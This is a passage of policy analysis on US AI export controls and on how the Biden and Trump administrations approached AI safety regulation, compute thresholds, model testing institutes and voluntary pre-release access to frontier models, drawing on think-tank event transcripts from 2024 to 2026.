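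Brett Fortnam of Inside U.S. Trade asked why BIS was issuing so many rules in its last days. Estevez said a new team would lose months getting oriented, and he wanted to leave it a clean desk. This was reasonable for rules with bipartisan support, but it fits the diffusion rule less well because that rule left the new team a large task. Allen had said on the podcast that the Biden administration knew it was leaving the implementation to Trump, and that the rule would take effect unless Trump's officials acted to stop it. Estevez noted that they would have 120 days to make changes.

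Fortnam also asked whether China could get the same results through "parallel processing", probably meaning linking many weaker chips. Estevez seems to have thought the question was about licensing procedures, and said he knew of no such process in the rule. A year later, Estevez gave The Wire China an answer about cost and electricity that would have been a good reply to Fortnam.

### BIS's flat budget

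Estevez used the event to ask for more money for BIS, though he would never get to spend it. Apart from funds for a new office that deals with risks such as Chinese software in cars, BIS's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, while the number of licence applications had at least doubled. Rules that once ran to 30 pages now ran to 250. Estevez joked that his computer dated from McKinley's presidency, and staff had to search by hand to find out which licences a company on the Entity List had received.

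He had made the same case at CSIS in December 2022, when the think tank published its report on BIS's technology. The report called that technology "dreadful" and estimated that better tools could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022) reported that Allen put the price of the tools and the staff to use them at about $45 million a year, or "a helicopter or two". Estevez "wholeheartedly concurred" and predicted that China, like Russia, would "throw the kitchen sink" at evading the controls. Allen recalled in January 2025 telling Estevez during that visit that smugglers' budgets seemed to have grown tenfold while BIS's had not grown at all.

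The shortage was worst in enforcement. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement chief said the bureau had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, compared with more than 32 million exports in 2021 of goods with both civilian and military uses. That is over 200,000 exports per agent. Estevez put the number of agents at around 175 in 2026 and still thought it too small, especially for chips made outside America, sold legally to a third country and then smuggled onward.

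Fines can also deter violations, but Allen said some recent ones looked tiny compared with the sales involved. Estevez defended the $300 million settlement with the hard drive maker Seagate. He said BIS had started with a higher figure, but the law caps penalties and the agency has to consider whether a case is worth taking to court.

### What became of the diffusion rule

Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and told its staff not to enforce it. The department kept up the pressure on China with new guidance, described in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

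The announcement left the rule legally in effect, because an agency has to issue a new regulation to cancel an old one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun that process. In February BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to cancel parts of the diffusion rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also decided, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, that the promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

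Estevez corrected his interviewer in 2026, saying that the administration had not scrapped the rule and that it was "still on the books". He said he had never been "a big fan" of some of its details, but he wanted to keep the conditions on large chip purchases, such as cybersecurity, physical security and limits on who could use a data centre remotely.

### Huang argues against the controls

Jensen Huang spoke at CSIS on 3 December 2025, in a conversation with its president, John Hamre. In May he had said that "export control was a failure", according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). Before the CSIS event he met members of the Senate banking committee and pressed them to drop a provision from a bill, according to The National (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Mike Rounds, one of the four senators behind Schumer's roadmap, called the discussion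 "very healthy" and that his fellow Republican John Kennedy skipped it.

In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang said that America had "conceded" the world's second-largest technology market. He said that China's AI industry hadn't suffered without American chips, though people had expected it to, and that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, a Chinese industry a tenth the size of its rivals would catch up in about five years, but Huang didn't say how big China's industry was, and industries rarely keep doubling for long. He also said that American chips were still generations ahead, which is roughly what one would expect if the controls were working.

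He accepted some controls, agreeing that adversaries should not get sensitive technology and that American companies should have the best chips first. Beyond that, he wanted Nvidia to sell around the world, earn money for research and make American technology the standard. Estevez rejected this argument in his 2026 interview. He said China habitually learned from foreign technology, undercut its makers and took over the market, so selling it chips would only work for a while.

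Huang said that China had also banned Nvidia, perhaps making it the first company in history banned by both sides. If China had banned it, lifting the American controls would not by itself win the market back, which was a problem for Huang's case. Hamre didn't pursue this. He was more interested in China's subsidies and asked whether Nvidia had a level playing field against Huawei.

Huang was dismissive about smuggling. He said one of Nvidia's systems weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and that he "would love to see" someone smuggle enough of them to fill a data centre. This is a fair point about complete systems, but smugglers can move smaller hardware. Estevez recalled that American prosecutors were charging people with smuggling chips of the same type as Nvidia's H200 on the day Trump announced that the company could sell the H200 to China. But he agreed with Huang that smuggling was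 unlikely to supply as many chips as China needed.

### The H200 and remote access

Trump made that announcement on 8 December, five days after Huang's visit to CSIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy to match in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sale, since the H200 was "multiples better" than the limit his team had set.

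He was more worried about remote access than smuggling. A Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The Trump administration later moved to close this gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

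The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. Estevez had said controls were meant to cause delay, and this estimate of the delay comes from a company that would experience it.

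## Advisers of two presidents on AI safety and regulation, 2024 and 2025

Between July 2024 and July 2025, three officials explained presidential AI policy at CSIS, and each discussed Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), described the work it assigned to her. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended it after Donald Trump had promised to revoke it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, explained the plan that replaced it. The government had already published the policies before each talk.

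### What the order required

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Its main demand on companies is in section 4.2 of the text in the Federal Register (2023). There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for the sake of national defence, to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department. A developer of a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about:

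- any training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, and any steps the company took to make the model safer

The order defined these models by the dangers they might pose, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. It's hard to know whether an unfinished model will be able to do such things, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

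An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, 30,000 chips would perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 96 days to reach the general threshold of 10^26. They would pass the biological threshold in under two and a half hours. The general threshold therefore applied only to companies that could use a huge data centre for months, while a much smaller laboratory could reach the biological one.

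Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models that might help with cyberattacks. But it did not require a licence to train or release a model, or make companies give their models to the government for testing.

### Kelly on the AI Safety Institute

Kelly spoke on 31 July 2024. The order had given NIST, the standards agency that housed her institute, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development, and the deadline was the previous Friday. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the government published three final documents that Friday, including a guide to the risks of generative AI, and a draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models. Kelly, who had helped develop the order at the White House, came to explain this work.

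Under Kelly's strategy, the institute's staff would test new models before release, publish advice on how to test models and limit their risks, and do their own research on open scientific questions. Allen asked why one small body should do all three, since the National Science Foundation normally handles basic research and other agencies test products. Kelly answered that even developers did not know why models produced some of their outputs, and that the field changed so fast that each activity had to inform the others. Her head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

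Allen also asked why the government needed its own experts if companies already wanted to sell safe products. Kelly said that the stakes were high, that laboratories were adopting different standards, and that federal agencies knew things about cyberattacks and biological risks that companies did not. The last reason is the most persuasive, because a company can't simply hire people who know what the government keeps secret.

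The draft on misuse had seven objectives but no legal force. Allen suggested that it might work anyway, because a bank's technology chief could read it and, before buying a model from Google or Microsoft, ask the company to show that it had followed the draft. Kelly agreed. Such requests give companies a reason to comply when a failure would hurt their customers, but a bank has less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

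Kelly said that most models then on the market had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for compulsory reports, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation. BIS, the export control bureau, was in charge of the reports and had not finished its rules. When Allen asked whether companies would have to report safety problems, Kelly said there were still open questions. She also said the government had met every deadline in the order. The unfinished rules don't necessarily contradict this, since Commerce could demand reports under the interim threshold while BIS worked on permanent rules.

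Kelly's own institute would not confine itself to models above the 10^26 computing threshold. Smaller and more efficient models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were doing better on scientific tests, and she wanted to track what models could do as well as their size. A computing threshold is weak in this respect, because a dangerous model may fall below it.

Much of the conversation concerned foreign partners. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Kelly said its purpose was to "bring the nerds together" after leaders had made the broad commitments at summits. She wanted members to share research, agree on how to test models and perhaps test some open-source models jointly. She mentioned Canada's work on reducing risks and Singapore's on detecting AI-generated content. The closest partner was Britain's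 institute, which had made much of its testing software freely available. Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year.

Allen illustrated the commercial benefit with a hypothetical safety score. Europe might demand a 10 and America only a 5, but if both measured the score the same way, a company would not need a separate testing department for each market. Kelly said this was one of the outcomes she wanted. The network was to meet in San Francisco that November, and by the end of the year she expected to begin testing models before their release.

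### Buchanan defends the order

Both things had happened by the time Buchanan spoke at the NTT-sponsored conference on 9 December 2024, when Biden had 42 days left in office. According to the CSIS transcript, Buchanan said that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give AISI early access to their systems, including an OpenAI system released a few days before.

Allen began with a previous panelist's complaint that the executive order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from before ChatGPT, seemed to come from a different administration than the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The order dealt with matters such as health care, hiring and housing, while the memorandum was about using AI to defend the country and keeping America ahead.

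Buchanan explained the memorandum by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet. The Defense Department had funded those technologies, so the government understood and could shape them. But private companies had funded frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, and the government had little control over what those companies released. Defence agencies had used narrower kinds of AI for decades. According to the memorandum, these were no longer enough, and it set out how the agencies should adopt frontier models.

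He replied to the complaint by saying that the same people had written all the documents and that the documents were consistent. Shared authorship alone doesn't prove consistency, but he also argued that people saw a clash because they assumed that caution slows technology down, whereas "you can go faster when you go safer". Early railways had many accidents until companies and the government worked out safety standards, and then trains went faster and crashed less. He said aviation was similar.

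The railway example supports his point about speed better than his preference for voluntary standards. In 1893 Congress passed a law requiring American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, and an airliner needs a government certificate before carrying passengers. If AI is like trains and aircraft, the order may have been too lenient.

Buchanan insisted that the order was light. He spoke of "no AI regulation" and called AISI "totally non-regulatory". He was right about AISI, because companies chose whether to work with it. But "no AI regulation" was inaccurate, because it left out the reports that companies were legally required to make to Commerce. "Light touch" is still a fair description of an order that made a few companies disclose what they were building and then let them release it.

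Allen pressed Buchanan on why the latest export controls had not dealt with chip smuggling or with TSMC's production of AI chips for Huawei, which Allen called "a five-alarm fire". Buchanan said those controls addressed a different part of the problem and hinted that more was coming, perhaps including limits on the number of chips. The AI diffusion rule followed five weeks later.

Earlier in the conversation, Allen had asked which parts of the order Trump had to keep. Buchanan joked that anything he left out would be cut. He listed building AI infrastructure in America, making systems safe, attracting talent, using AI for national security and keeping China from building the technology on its own. He forecast "far more continuity than not continuity", though he expected disagreement over how AI applied to domestic agencies. He was also confident that Trump's team would want one set of standards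 rather than 50 in the United States and 193 around the world. Buchanan had good reason to make these policies sound uncontroversial, because Trump's team could soon cancel them.

### Kratsios on the AI Action Plan

Kratsios, the director of OSTP, the White House science office, came to CSIS on 30 July 2025, a week after the White House had published the AI Action Plan and Trump had signed three related executive orders. His office had received 10,000 responses when it asked the public what the plan should contain. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he describes three pillars:

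- Innovation: rules that leave companies free to experiment, money for research, and wider use of AI in fields such as science
- Infrastructure: more electricity and data centres, with faster permits and more trained workers
- Exports: getting other countries to use American chips, cloud services, models and applications

Kratsios said he would measure success on infrastructure by the time from a permit application to the start of construction. Workers were also scarce, and the head of a company building the Stargate data centre in Texas had told him it was flying in electricians from more than 40 states.

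On exports, Allen asked why American companies needed help when foreign customers were already queuing for their technology. Kratsios recalled his attempts during Trump's first term to persuade other governments to remove equipment made by Huawei. They often refused even when they could get better Western technology, because nobody offered it in a convenient package. He wanted to avoid this problem with AI by selling whole systems, as he had also argued at Meridian, and by getting federal lenders, which were used to financing aircraft and ports, to fund them.

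Kratsios said that in the previous administration "fear was what led almost all of their policy decisions". He said it was obsessed with existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, and had mounted a "complete assault" on the industry. His claim about fear fits the reporting rule, which defines a dangerous model by listing frightening possibilities. But "almost all" is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which pushed defence agencies to adopt AI faster, or with an order that Kelly said also set out to attract AI talent and fund research.

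### The attack on 10^26

In his most specific criticism, Kratsios said the computing threshold made no sense because a think tank had pulled the number out of thin air and more than 33 models had already passed it.

Kratsios's count of 33 models above the 10^26 threshold looks too high. A year earlier Kelly had put the leading models at about 10^25, and each run above 10^26 would need about 30,000 chips for three months. Kratsios gave no source, and he may have been thinking of models above 10^25, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Even if he was right, 33 reports are not many for a government to read. The order had also told Commerce to update the threshold regularly, so he was criticizing an interim figure as though it were permanent. Kelly's worry that capable models might never reach the threshold was better founded than his objection that too many passed it.

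The threshold would probably have needed raising later in 2025 anyway, but Kratsios's own ideas also depended on measuring computing power. To keep Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, he wanted operators to check who their customers were and monitor the size of training runs. Flagging large runs would also require a definition of "large". Biden's order had told Commerce to propose similar rules for cloud companies, with 10^26 as the interim threshold.

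### Testing, chips and state laws

The Trump administration had renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kratsios said that nobody had been able to define "safety", and that the old institute had set out to evaluate models for problems related to diversity policies, among other things. At CSIS, Kelly had described different priorities, above all cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Kratsios wanted CAISI to work on measurement. Testing a model for biological risk meant having a biologist try to get dangerous answers out of it, and he doubted that this could become a standard method around the world. Good measurements could also help a bank, for example, check whether a model leaked customers' data.

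He considered biological and other weapons risks "critically important" and said the government should evaluate them, with experts from places such as the national laboratories. He largely agreed with Kelly and Buchanan about who should test models for such risks. He objected to letting them dominate policy. These risks were one item in a 30-page plan that covered some 90 others.

Allen pointed to an apparent contradiction between the plan's call for stricter enforcement of export controls and the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Kratsios said it was not "a free-for-all sale", because BIS would judge each licence application. When Allen asked whether the usual bans on military and intelligence buyers would apply, Kratsios said only that one could imagine BIS considering them. He said the most advanced chips should stay out of China. Four months later, Trump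 decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, which made it harder to tell which chips the administration considered too advanced to sell there.

Allen also cited a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips had been smuggled that year. Kratsios thought smuggling got more attention than it deserved, because the racks weigh tons and inspectors can count them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made much the same argument at CSIS that December. Counting works if inspectors can get into the building, but it misses chips that never reached a declared data centre.

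Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Kratsios argued that a start-up could not afford to comply with different laws in California and Colorado, while big companies had enough lawyers to do so. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding grants, and Allen asked whether the White House was using every power it had. Kratsios admitted that such measures were "pretty niche" and that Congress would have to provide the real solution. He preferred existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration, for example, judging AI used in medical diagnosis.

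Allen had worked with Kratsios in the first Trump administration and repeatedly praised the plan, especially its acceptance of trade-offs. He asked good questions about exports and smuggling but did not challenge the claims about Biden's order. When Kratsios attacked the threshold, Allen added that "a bunch of regulatory hooks" had depended on it, though a year earlier he had told Kelly that the order did not do much to regulate AI development. The transcript includes no audience questions, and nobody on stage asked where the figure of 33 came from.

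### How Buchanan's forecast fared

Trump revoked the order, which removed the legal basis for the compulsory reports. Three days later, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order and to write an action plan, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database.

AISI did much better, despite being renamed CAISI. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release. Buchanan had described the same arrangement and said he didn't see why it shouldn't be bipartisan.

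The national security memorandum remained in force for more than a year under Trump, who replaced it in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Yet the new memorandum also directs agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, build secure computing facilities and recruit outside experts, goals that would have been familiar to Buchanan. It also addresses a newer concern by forbidding suppliers to switch off or alter a system that soldiers rely on unless they have prior approval.

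Both administrations wanted data centres built in America but took different approaches. Buchanan wanted clean power and said that faster permits did not mean lower environmental standards. Kratsios wanted to exempt large data centres from some environmental reviews. Buchanan was only partly right about China, because Trump kept many of the chip controls but abandoned the diffusion rule and allowed the H200 sales.

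Buchanan was right that Trump's team would dislike 50 standards, although he meant technical standards and they were mainly trying to stop state laws. After Trump issued an order on a national AI policy framework, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Buchanan's forecast was much more accurate about the government's aims than about the documents his colleagues had written.

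### Early access to frontier models, 2026

The greatest change came from a model rather than a change of president. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The resulting alarm in Washington led the White House to reverse course and support some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

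On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives agencies 60 days to set up a secret process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select. That period falls before this early, limited release, though some news reports described it as 30 days before public release. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

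An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that David Sacks, a former White House adviser to Trump on AI, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called parts of Trump's order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's, Eastern Mirror reported. Both orders respond to concern about cyberattacks, but their methods differ. Biden's order required companies to send in reports, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself, which would tell the government far more if they agree. Trump's order also uses a model's abilities as the test, as Kelly had wanted, and so avoids the main fault of the 10^26 threshold. The drawback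 is that the test is secret, so a developer has to ask the government about it, whereas it could work out for itself whether it had passed 10^26. The 2026 order covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's also dealt with biological weapons and loss of human control.

CAISI, which Kratsios had presented as the home of AI measurement, doesn't appear in the order. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role and leaves the decisions to the NSA. An administration official later said the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

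On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official documents, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having the companies police themselves.
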